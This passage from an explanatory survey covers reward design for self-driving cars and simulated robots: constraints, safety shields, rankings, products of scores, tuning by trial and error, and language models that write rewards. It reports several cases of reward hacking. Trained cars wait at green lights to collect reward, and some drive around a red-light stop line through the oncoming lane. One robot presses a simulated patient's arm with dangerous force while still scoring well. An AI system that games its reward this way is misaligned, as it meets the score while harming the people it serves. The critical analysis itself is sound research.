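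The designer can also take a limit from outside data, such as the crash record of human drivers. If the limit is stated per kilometre, it stays the same when trips get shorter, unlike the crash penalty in the earlier example. The limit still implies a trade-off between collisions and completed trips, which the designer can find afterwards. Here one collision counts as much as 4.5 completed trips, which might persuade the designer that the limit is too loose.

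With a limit of 10, the best option is to drive normally on two trips out of three and hastily on the third, which averages 10 collisions and 920 completed trips. At λ = 4 the normal policy, the hasty policy and every mixture of them all score 920, so the weight alone can't distinguish the mixture that meets the limit from the hasty policy that breaks it. This fits Skalse and Abate's theorem about minimum standards. In practice λ tends to drift up and down around 4 while the car alternates between the two styles. Because the limit applies to averages, a mixture of rushing and crawling still beats the compromise policy that no weights select.

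A constraint gives no credit for reducing collisions below the limit. If two policies both meet the limit, one with 900 completed trips and 5 collisions beats one with 899 trips and none, unless the designer also penalizes collisions. Strict limits are also hard to check. If the limit is one collision per 500,000 km, a car with twice that collision rate still has a 14% chance of covering 500,000 km without one, so the algorithm needs many millions of kilometres to adjust λ reliably. It also raises λ only after the car has crashed too often.

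A *safety shield* avoids these crashes by removing dangerous actions before learning starts. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) describes a tool that builds a shield with UPPAAL, a program that searches every state a model can reach. UPPAAL keeps only the actions that cannot cause a collision or take the car off the road, whatever the modelled traffic does. Reinforcement learning then looks for the highest reward among the remaining actions. The car still needs a reward because the safe actions include waiting at a junction until time has almost run out.

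The guarantee covers the model, and a real road may differ from it. In earlier experiments that Gu cites, computing time grew exponentially with the length of the drive, and the car had only two turning rates. Gu's newer version allows finer steering. Sometimes UPPAAL finds no safe plan, and then it is hard to tell whether sensor error or the control logic is the cause.

### Safety first, then progress

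Under a weighted sum, enough small losses outweigh a large one. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of a car behind an obstacle that blocks its road. A human driver would wait as long as necessary, but a car that loses a little reward at every step may get a higher total reward by hitting the obstacle.

A *lexicographic* ranking prevents this. It compares two policies on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break a tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. Censi and colleagues extended the idea to driving in 2019 with *rulebooks*. A rulebook arranges rules in a graph, with the most important at the top, and scores how badly the car violates each one. Some pairs of rules can remain unranked.

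A strict ranking can stop the car from moving. Suppose a drive to work has a one in ten million chance of a collision and a parked car has none. The parked car is safer, so progress never counts. In the earlier break-even calculation, the car would have to cover an infinite distance per crash. The ranking breaks the continuity axiom, because no probability of arriving below 1 makes the drive as good as staying parked. Learned estimates make the problem worse, since they are noisy and two actions almost never tie exactly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* warns that a car may give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, to the point of standing still.

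A designer can turn the ranking back into weights. In their junction experiment, Abouelazm and colleagues scaled each goal to a common range and gave level i of the hierarchy a weight of βⁱ⁻¹, where β is less than 1. Rulebooks often rank progress last, but the researchers ranked it near the top because a car with too little weight on progress might learn never to move. With β = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The designer chooses one number instead of three, but a gain of 0.5 on the second level, worth 0.25 after weighting, still outweighs a loss of 0.2 on the first. The formula also doesn't set the weight on collisions, road exits and arrivals, which the researchers tuned by experiment.

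*Beyond Scalar Rewards* keeps the ranking and adds a tolerance. It ranks safety (collisions and leaving the road) first, then risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each goal and each available action, a neural network predicts the range of possible returns, from bad luck to good. An action's score on that goal depends on how far this range falls short of the best available return at each level of luck. Starting with safety, the algorithm removes every action that another beats by more than the tolerance, then compares the rest on the next goal. The car picks at random from the actions that remain after comfort.

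Suppose the safety scores are 0 for waiting, −0.15 for creeping forward and −0.3 for driving off, with a tolerance of 0.2. Driving off is ruled out because it scores more than 0.2 below waiting, but creeping forward ties with waiting. If these two also tie on risk and lane keeping, the car chooses between them on progress and creeps forward. With no tolerance, it would wait.

The researchers trained cars in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights and tested them at three unfamiliar ones. Each cell gives the percentage of successful drives, then the percentage with a collision:

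| Method | 50% traffic | 75% traffic | Full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7 / 24.8 | 51.3 / 47.2 | 43.4 / 53.8 |
| Weighted sum, several networks heads | 70.4 / 27.2 | 53.2 / 45.1 | 49.8 / 48.5 |
| Ranking, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3 / 21.7 | 58.0 / 40.3 | 45.5 / 51.2 |
| Ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6 / 17.5 | 67.9 / 31.4 | 63.7 / 35.3 |
| Partial ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 79.7 / 16.1 | 63.0 / 33.7 | 64.2 / 34.3 |

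With the smaller tolerance, the ranking raised the success rate by 8 to 20 percentage points over the plain weighted sum. Successes, collisions and road exits add up to almost 100%, so the cars did not achieve this by staying put. Each figure averages three training runs, and the plain weighted sum's success rate had a standard deviation of 16 to 18 points in the busier traffic. Both baselines used a single weighting scheme, so better weights might have narrowed the gap.

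The choice of tolerance matters about as much as the choice of a weight would. In full traffic, doubling it to 0.4 removed nearly all of the improvement and left the ranking performing worse than the stronger baseline. The tolerance is also no easier to interpret than a weight, since 0.2 is a difference between normalised scores and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of collisions per kilometre.

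A tolerance can also make preferences circular. When the actions above are compared in pairs, with the same scores, driving off beats creeping forward because they tie on safety and driving off makes more progress. Creeping forward beats waiting for the same reason. But waiting beats driving off, because the safety gap of 0.3 exceeds the tolerance. This breaks the transitivity axiom, so no single number per action can reproduce these choices, and removing one option can change which of the other two wins.

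The partial ranking in the last row places risk and lane keeping below safety and above progress, but doesn't rank them against each other. It did about as well as the full ranking. Leaving two goals unranked means the designer doesn't have to compare them, and if clearance and progress were unranked, a slightly larger gap could no longer rule out moving. But the car still has to choose when the two goals conflict, and here it chooses at random.

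Even with safety ranked first, the car crashed on more than a third of its drives in full traffic. The ranking determines which predictions the algorithm consults first, but the accuracy of those predictions limits how safe the car can be.

### Multiplying scores

A product can represent the preference of the passenger with the two coins, who valued speed only if the trip ended safely. If *crash* and *fast* are each 1 or 0, the passenger's four values are:

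u = (1 − crash) × (0.6 + 0.4 · fast)

Driving benchmarks use the same structure. nuPlan, which replays recorded traffic, scores a drive from 0 to 100 with a weighted average of progress, time to collision, obedience to the speed limit and comfort. A collision or other serious fault sets the score to zero. Since no term is negative, zero is the lowest possible score, so a crash can never raise the score, whereas it could raise the traffic reward in the first section.

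Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained cars on a reward of this kind:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers in the current step. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and lower while the car breaks it. A car that speeds for a tenth of the route with a factor of 0.5 therefore loses 5 of the 100 available points. Serious faults such as collisions end the drive, and T subtracts one more point for a collision or a red light. Factors for faults that an untrained car can't avoid, such as jerky driving, have to stay above zero, because otherwise the car would earn no reward at first and have nothing to learn from.

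They compared this with the reward of Roach, a popular driving policy for CARLA. Hand-written rules compute a desired speed, position and heading, and Roach's reward adds up terms for how close the car is to each. Some cars trained on it learned to wait at green lights. A stationary car at a red light earns the full speed reward, and lights in CARLA stay red for much longer than they stay green, so the car could collect more reward by waiting for the next red.

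The test score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each fault. The two columns differ in the *mini-batch* size, the number of recorded steps behind each update of the network:

| Reward | 256 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (product) | 21 | 38 |

With large mini-batches, the cars trained on the sum learned not to drive on many routes, because staying still earned good rewards for position and heading and a poor one only for speed. Under the product, a car that covers no distance earns nothing. At the best setting for each reward, the scores differ by only 4 points, about as much as they vary between training runs. Scale helped more, since large mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel. With 300 million steps of experience, up from 10 million, the score roughly doubled to 64.

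The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication, because the new reward also dropped the rules for desired speed and position, and it resembles the test score much more closely than Roach's reward does. Planners made entirely of hand-written rules still scored higher than CaRL. One, which had inside information about the scenarios, scored 73 in CARLA. In nuPlan's two kinds of traffic, PDM scored 92.8 and 92.1, against 91.3 and 90.6 for CaRL. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues had to add a constant bonus per step, because the simulation continues after the car has arrived and the product did not reward safe driving after that.

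CaRL also fails the parked-car test. Without discounting, a parked car scores 0 and one that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept T small so that a beginner would not score lower by driving than by staying parked. The trained car still had far fewer collisions than Roach, which makes sense because a car that crashes halfway misses the other 50 points.

A score that drops to zero for the whole drive after a crash does only slightly better on the parked-car test. If a car that stays at home also scores zero, any chance of arriving gives driving a higher expected score than staying at home. To make a crash worse than staying at home, the designer has to subtract a penalty, and so must again choose how large it should be. Like a collision flag, a zero also gives the car no reason to brake once a crash is certain.

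Products contain exchange rates too. As long as every factor is positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(RC × p₁ × p₂) = log RC + log p₁ + log p₂

A designer who sets a factor of 0.5 for speeding has decided that a kilometre covered while speeding is worth half a kilometre covered legally. Benchmarks differ in such choices. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and penalises hard braking, so running a red light can raise the nuPlan score.

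This matters more now that researchers train directly on benchmark scores. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this is common with NAVSIM, another benchmark, whose score covers collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. They add that fixed rules often miss how drivers interact, such as whether a car yields at the right moment, so researchers often combine the rules with learned rewards.

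### One policy for many weightings

A designer who can't choose the weights in advance could train a policy for each plausible combination and compare the results, but with ten weights and three values for each, that would take 59,049 policies. Instead, the designer can train one network that receives the weights as input, along with the state of the road. For each training drive, the algorithm draws new weights at random and uses them to compute the car's reward, so the network learns to drive under all of them. After training, anyone can change the driving style by changing the weights.

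Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this on a huge scale with GigaFlow, a simulator in which up to 150 road users share a small map and one network controls them all. The reward is a hand-written sum of terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, and staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, with penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for excessive acceleration and jerk. Every road user gets its own random weights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Road users can't see each other's weights, so each has to learn to cope with all of these behaviours.

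Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days, cost less than $5 per million km, or $8,000 in total, and used no human driving data. A single policy beat the best specialised systems on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic. In 44,097 Waymax scenarios it had 187 collisions, only five of which the researchers judged to be both avoidable and the car's fault. In a longer simulation, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents.

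This is the best evidence so far that a hand-written weighted sum can produce a strong driver, at least in simulation. The 3 million km figure needs some care because the same network drove the other cars. Distelzweig and colleagues found that policies trained against copies of themselves hardly ever caused collisions with those copies, but caused at least ten times as many with rule-based traffic. They trained those policies with fixed weights, and they regard GigaFlow's random weights as an effective remedy.

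Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce GigaFlow in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, with mixed results. They used a similar reward, a map of Tartu in Estonia, a network a tenth of the size and much less experience. On three sets of CARLA routes, the model that was better at avoiding collisions scored 29, 17 and 23 out of 100, while GigaFlow scored 93, 99 and 92.

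Collisions were not the main reason, since this model had roughly as few as GigaFlow, even though the collision penalty looks very low. At its maximum, the penalty subtracts 2 for a collision at 10 metres per second. Each waypoint along the route adds 0.25, so eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving, make up for it. But the car also loses its future rewards when a collision ends the drive, which probably explains much of why collisions were still rare.

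Most of the lost points came from traffic violations. The reward penalised crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Changing the penalty's weight would not prevent this, because the car never incurs the penalty. Most of the other red-light violations arose because CARLA defines the offence differently from the reward.

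Their reward also had no term for stopping or yielding at stop lines. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, there were no crashes, but the car with priority gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the network changed the outcome of only one encounter. Such a private convention can work between two copies of the same policy, but a human driver would not know it. *SPACeR* (2025) raises this as a general concern about policies that learn only from reward and from each other.

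The adjustable weights worked, but their effects were not always predictable. Pairs of cars that both had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of pairs and 8% of collisions. The weight on leaving the road had an effect only at the bottom of its range and made no visible difference above 0.25. Distelzweig and colleagues got three driving styles from one network. The aggressive style caused the most collisions, as expected, but the cautious style caused slightly more than the normal one, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic provokes accidents.

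Watching the car drive under different weights helps, but somebody still has to search through the settings, and each setting is a weighted sum with the gaps described in the previous section. The designer must also choose the range of each weight before training starts, and Distelzweig and colleagues see the design effort as having moved to this choice. If the highest collision weight in that range is still too low, a passenger who asks for a safer ride needs a setting that the network has never trained on.

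## Tuning the reward by trial and error

Designers still have to choose numbers whether they add, rank or multiply their goals, and most do so by experiment. In driving, for example, they write a weighted sum, train a car on it, watch the car drive, adjust whichever weight or feature seems to be at fault, and train again. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had repeated some version of this loop until the car drove well enough. The practice is also common outside driving, according to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). Of the 24 reinforcement learning practitioners surveyed, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

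Tuning by trial and error has advantages. A designer who doesn't know whether the penalty for following too closely should be 0.2 or 0.3 can usually see that a car is tailgating, and can raise the penalty until it stops. Watching the car also exposes loopholes in the reward that are hard to spot in the formula.

Knox and colleagues object that tuning the reward by trial and error changes the problem to suit the solution. The reward is supposed to define good driving, regardless of what a particular algorithm can easily learn. Weights tuned this way may suit only one algorithm, one length of training and one set of test situations. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final car for longer than the cars they watched while tuning, so even the final run may fall outside the range they tested. The reward also favours the algorithm it was tuned with, which makes comparisons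 with other algorithms unfair.

A half-trained car stays parked under a large crash penalty, so a designer might lower the penalty until the car drives, and then publish that value. More training may make the car much safer, but the reward will still favor driving over parking for a car that crashes as often as the half-trained one did. Nobody has shown that the published penalties were chosen this way, though it would explain why they are so low.

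Knox and colleagues accept trial-and-error tuning in two cases. Designers may tune shaping rewards freely, because shaping is part of the learning method and doesn't change the task's definition. They may also change the true reward when watching the car teaches them something about what they want, as long as the change only reflects what they learned. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a designer who raises the penalty for harsh braking after an uncomfortable test drive has changed their mind about what they want or is just fixing the car's behavior.

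### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues tested both people and algorithms on *Hungry Thirsty*, a game on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The player moves, eats or drinks, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The player is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so the designer has just four numbers to set. Here are the true reward and one that a participant wrote:

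| State | True reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Before studying people, Booth and colleagues built 5,196 rewards from a fixed set of values, leaving out some obviously wrong ones. They trained players on each reward with a standard algorithm, Q-learning, and ranked the rewards by how long the players went without hunger. Then they changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and ranked the rewards again. The old and new rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

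One human-written reward led to a total of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with one algorithm but only 107 steps with another. Luck may explain part of this gap, since each score averages only ten training runs. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 runs each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000 steps, a smaller but still large gap. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the true reward without any shaping.

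The 30 participants came from four American research universities, and included 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten whose agents did best would get a $10 bonus. The food and water could be in any two corners, so the reward had to work for every layout. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its results with those of the best policy under the true reward. When the food and water were close together, 25 of the 30 rewards passed this check, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 experts (53%) had written rewards that failed to capture the intended task.

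The reward in the table works when the food is close and fails when it is far away. A player that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but rarely thirsty, and by a rough calculation earns between 0.45 and 0.5 per step. If it instead walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back, it earns about 0.6 per step when the food is three steps away. When the food is nine steps away, the player often gets thirsty before it arrives and has to turn round, so the average falls to about 0.4 and the best policy is never to eat. The participant had remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the player at the water.

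Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by comparing how good the states were, so not being thirsty got a higher number than being thirsty. This is a sensible way to judge a single moment, but the algorithm adds up the numbers over 200 steps, which only 30% of participants mentioned. The driving reward that gives a car 0.75 per step for standing still on an empty street has the same fault. Nearly all participants (97%) also added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true reward.

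Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the experts overfitted their rewards to an algorithm or its settings. This figure refers to 15 of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had discarded beat their final one by more than 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, with any one of three algorithms. Someone who had simply picked the worse of two rewards would therefore count too. However, some of the gaps were very large. With the same algorithm, one participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 and their final choice scored 1,031.

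We can infer little from a toy problem with a one-hour limit about how often a professional driving team makes such mistakes. The team would have months, but it would also have many more weights to set and no known right answer to check them against.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and another that the designer can tune freely as a setting of the learning algorithm. This matches Knox and colleagues' distinction between true and shaping rewards. Booth and colleagues also see their results as support for *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), discussed in the next section, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

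### Checking a reward without training on it

Training a new policy for every change of weights is slow, and it is also what ties the weights to one algorithm. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed comparing the reward directly with a person's judgement. The person ranks a few trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and a program ranks the same ones by their expected return. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the two rankings agree:

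σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

In their example, the reward is 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble in which the car arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

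| Outcome | Expected return | Rank by reward | Rank by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrives 90%, crashes 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four items make six pairs. The two rankings order five of the pairs the same way and reverse the one comparing parking with the gamble, so σ = (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.67.

If the penalty for a crash were 100 instead of 50, the gamble would be worth −1, the parked car would rank above it and the coefficient would be 1. A penalty of a million would also give a coefficient of 1, because the coefficient depends only on the order. To tell such penalties apart, the person would have to rank gambles with much rarer crashes, such as one in 50,000 trips, and people may find that as hard as setting the weight.

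A reward with a high coefficient can also have a serious fault. For example, a reward might subtract 1 for a crash and give nothing for anything else. Arriving and parking then both score 0, the gamble scores −0.1 and the crash −1. Five pairs are in the right order and one is tied, so σ = 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91, well above the other reward's 0.67. Yet cars researchers trained on rewards of this kind barely moved. The coefficient weights every pair equally, although a mistake about whether to drive at all matters more than most.

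Unlike several older measures, the coefficient does not require a correct reward for comparison. It stays the same if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number. It also stays the same if the designer adds potential-based shaping, as long as the trajectories being compared have the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Seeing only the rewards, they chose correctly 65% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They chose correctly 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. They also reported less mental effort. But the test favored the coefficient, because its "expert" ranking came from the true aim of the game, which the researchers also used to decide which reward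 was better. The coefficient therefore came close to giving participants the answer. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to collect.

### From tuning to learning

In a harder follow-up test, described in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and marked the better attempt in each, and the participants adjusted the weights to match these judgements. All participants could see the return their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. None trained a lander while tuning, so training results could not influence their choices.

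The researchers then trained landers on the finished rewards. On average, the landers reached the pad in 63% of attempts with the coefficient and 20% without it. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the groups were tiny. The 20% average and its standard error would be the same if one of the five participants without the coefficient had written a reward that always worked and the other four had written rewards that never did.

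Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights an average of 44 times, so the researchers had a computer do the tuning. A count of correctly ordered pairs is hard to optimise, because a small change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged. They replaced it with a smooth version, the average over all pairs of:

y · tanh( α · (G₁ − G₂) )

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, and α sets how quickly. A pair that the reward misranks by a wide margin so counts for little more than one it misranks by a moderate margin, which limits the effect of a careless judgement.

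Landers trained on the learned weights reached the pad 70% of the time. A more common way of learning from comparisons gave 50%, but the difference could easily be chance. Lunar Lander's own hand-written reward, a weighted sum of eight features with very unequal weights, gave 100%. A hand-written reward can therefore succeed, although somebody presumably put a lot of work into this one and the task has a single clear goal.

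The same researchers also learned driving styles for the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They kept most of the hand-written reward and learned only the weights on the overtaking reward and the collision penalty, both 0.5 by default. From 118 comparisons, the method learned an aggressive style, with a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and almost zero on collisions, and a timid style, with zero on overtaking and 2.4 on collisions. The aggressive cars tried to overtake more often, hit other cars more often and finished higher than the timid ones. They did not finish significantly higher than cars trained on the default reward, partly because they lost time by colliding and driving off the track.

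### Language models that write rewards

Language models can now run the whole trial-and-error loop. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced one such system, Eureka, in 2024, and many later methods build on it. It works like this:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each of them.
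3. Eureka scores each policy on the task and keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.
4. The language model receives that reward with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, writes revised versions, and the loop starts again.

In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button, with terms for things like reaching the button and pressing it. After a million training steps, the policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained on the worst never succeeded.

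The paper's researchers, from the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, built a benchmark called BIRD to compare such systems fairly. They tested six published methods on up to 21 tasks with simulated robots, using the same language model, Claude Opus 5, to write all the rewards. Every method but one generated eight rewards in each of five rounds and trained a policy on each reward, for 40 policies in total.

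REvolve did best overall. It was designed for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure, and had people choose between videos of the results. BIRD used an automatic version that replaced the people with the benchmark's own measures, so the comparison does not show how well human judges would have guided it. The other methods performed about equally well, though they search in quite different ways.

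The researchers then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, in up to three of the methods and on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- judging each reward by whether its policy completed the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation

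With 30 choices, we would expect luck alone to make fewer than one look clearly helpful, so most of these effects are probably real. More elaborate ideas, such as maintaining 16 rewards at once, showed no clear benefit. The researchers tried 24 combinations of design choices on four tasks and arrived at two simple methods. These ranked first and second across all the tasks, and still did when the tasks used in development were excluded.

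Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the coefficients, much as a human designer would. Feedback still helped on hard tasks. In a separate test, Eureka wrote 16 rewards either all at once or over several rounds. The choice made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, but writing them all at once gave the worst results on the other three.

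The rewards did not become more like the ones the benchmarks' designers had written. The researchers measured this with a distance that is 0 when two rewards lead to the same best policies, comparing the first and last rounds for four methods on each of the ten robot-arm tasks. The distance fell significantly in one of these 40 comparisons and rose significantly in ten. A reward's distance from the hand-written one was also almost unrelated to how well its policy did. The search seems to find rewards that help a particular algorithm learn within a particular training time. Booth and colleagues would call this overfitting if the same rewards failed elsewhere, but BIRD did not test the finished rewards with other algorithms. It does report deliberately using a modest algorithm for the robot-arm tasks, because a stronger one solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward.

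### High scores for bad behaviour

Two of the researchers also watched 257 clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so in the way they would expect, which they called naturalness. Their completion ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores for robot arms, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

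One of the assistance tasks is to scratch a patient's itch. A policy that earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward pressed on the simulated patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons at one point. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward includes terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. A separate reward in the same benchmark, meant to reflect human preferences, gave the policy a poor score.

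The humanoid robots had to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 policies in the clips earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether training had caused the odd movements, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the fault was in the hand-written reward.

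Replacing the benchmark's reward with an AI judge does not solve the problem. Some methods use a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to rate each attempt from its frames. The judge did about as well as the human raters on poor policies. On good policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for people. It is therefore least reliable when the search must choose between a good policy and a very good one. Some camera angles also hid what mattered, which the researchers noticed only when a person looked at the clips.

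This is a small study. Both raters helped write the paper, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The experiments covered only robot control and did not systematically vary the language model. These limits matter for the averages, but much less for the itch-scratching robot, since one case is enough to show that dangerous behaviour can score highly.

### Better than human designers?

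The BIRD paper repeats a common claim that automatically written rewards "typically far surpass human-written ones", citing earlier work such as Eureka. Its own experiments do not test this claim, because they compare automatic methods with each other and include no policies trained on human-written rewards.

The claim also depends on who wrote the benchmark scores, and in these experiments people wrote all of them. The creators of the robot-arm tasks wrote the test for success, and the BIRD researchers wrote the scores for the assistance tasks. On three of the four sets of tasks, the methods with access to a benchmark measure chose the reward whose policy earned the most under the benchmark's hand-written reward. An automatic reward that wins on such a score has proved a better training aid for a goal that a person had already defined. This is useful and close to the tuning of shaping rewards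 that Knox and colleagues accept, but it does not show that a language model is better than a person at specifying what the robot should do.

A search that trains 40 policies and keeps the best has an advantage over a designer who can try only a few rewards. The experts in Hungry Thirsty tried about four each. A fair comparison would allow both the same number of training runs with the same algorithm, then test the winning rewards with a different algorithm.

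Automating the loop can spare a designer from tuning the reward's weights, but someone still has to decide before the search begins how the score will weigh competing goals, such as a car's speed and safety. If the score is average traffic speed, a successful search could return the car that waits on the ramp. The BIRD researchers expect stronger search methods to widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the score or the feedback.

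## Learning the weights from people

People who can't state the right weights may still be able to drive well, say which of two drives is better, or write a reward that works on the roads they have in mind. Each ability provides evidence about the weights. The methods below take the features as given and infer only the weights.

### Matching a driver's totals

Abbeel and Ng used demonstrations, arguing that showing a young adult how to drive is easier and more natural than telling them what the reward function is. A car can't repeat the teacher's path on a highway because the traffic is different every time, so their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature totals match the teacher's.

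They assume that the teacher is trying to maximise a linear reward, though not necessarily succeeding, and that the sizes of its weights add up to at most 1. Averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded drives gives an estimate of μ_E, the teacher's feature expectations. Now take a policy π whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the teacher's. For any weights w that meet the assumption:

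|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of w is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The car's value is therefore within ε of the teacher's under the teacher's own reward function, even if nobody knows that function.

The algorithm finds such a policy like this:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
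2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, that put the teacher ahead of every policy found so far by the widest possible margin t.
3. If t is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, calculate its feature expectations and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The loop produces a collection of policies, at least one of which performs within ε of the teacher, whatever the true weights are. The designer can examine the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the car can choose a policy at random before each drive, with probabilities that bring its average feature totals within ε of the teacher's.

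In the first example, the overtaking and cruising policies have totals of (9, 4, 5) and (6, 9, 1) for speed, middle lane and close following. Suppose these are the only policies available, and the teacher overtakes on half of their trips and cruises on the rest, for an average of (7.5, 6.5, 3). The teacher's true weights might be 0.5, 0.1 and −0.25, which make the two policies equally good.

If the algorithm starts with cruising, the weights with the widest margin point from the cruising totals to the teacher's. The difference is (1.5, −2.5, 2), or (0.42, −0.71, 0.57) after scaling to a length of 1. These weights penalise the middle lane and reward tailgating, because the teacher uses the middle lane less and tailgates more than the cruising car. Overtaking is the best policy under these weights. The teacher's totals lie halfway between those of cruising and overtaking, so in the next round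 no weights put the teacher ahead of both policies, and the algorithm stops.

A car that tosses a coin before each trip matches the teacher exactly under every possible weighting, but the only weights the algorithm needed had the wrong sign for two of the three features. Abbeel and Ng say that their method may not recover the true reward and that its guarantee doesn't depend on doing so.

The guarantee covers only averages, so the coin toss would also count as a perfect match for a teacher who drove moderately on every trip and had the same average totals.

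### Two minutes of driving

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a simple highway simulator. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Because it can't slow down, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five of the 15 features show which lane or roadside the car is in. The other ten give the distance in car lengths to the nearest car in its lane, where zero means a collision.

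One of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each:

- Nice: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road.
- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
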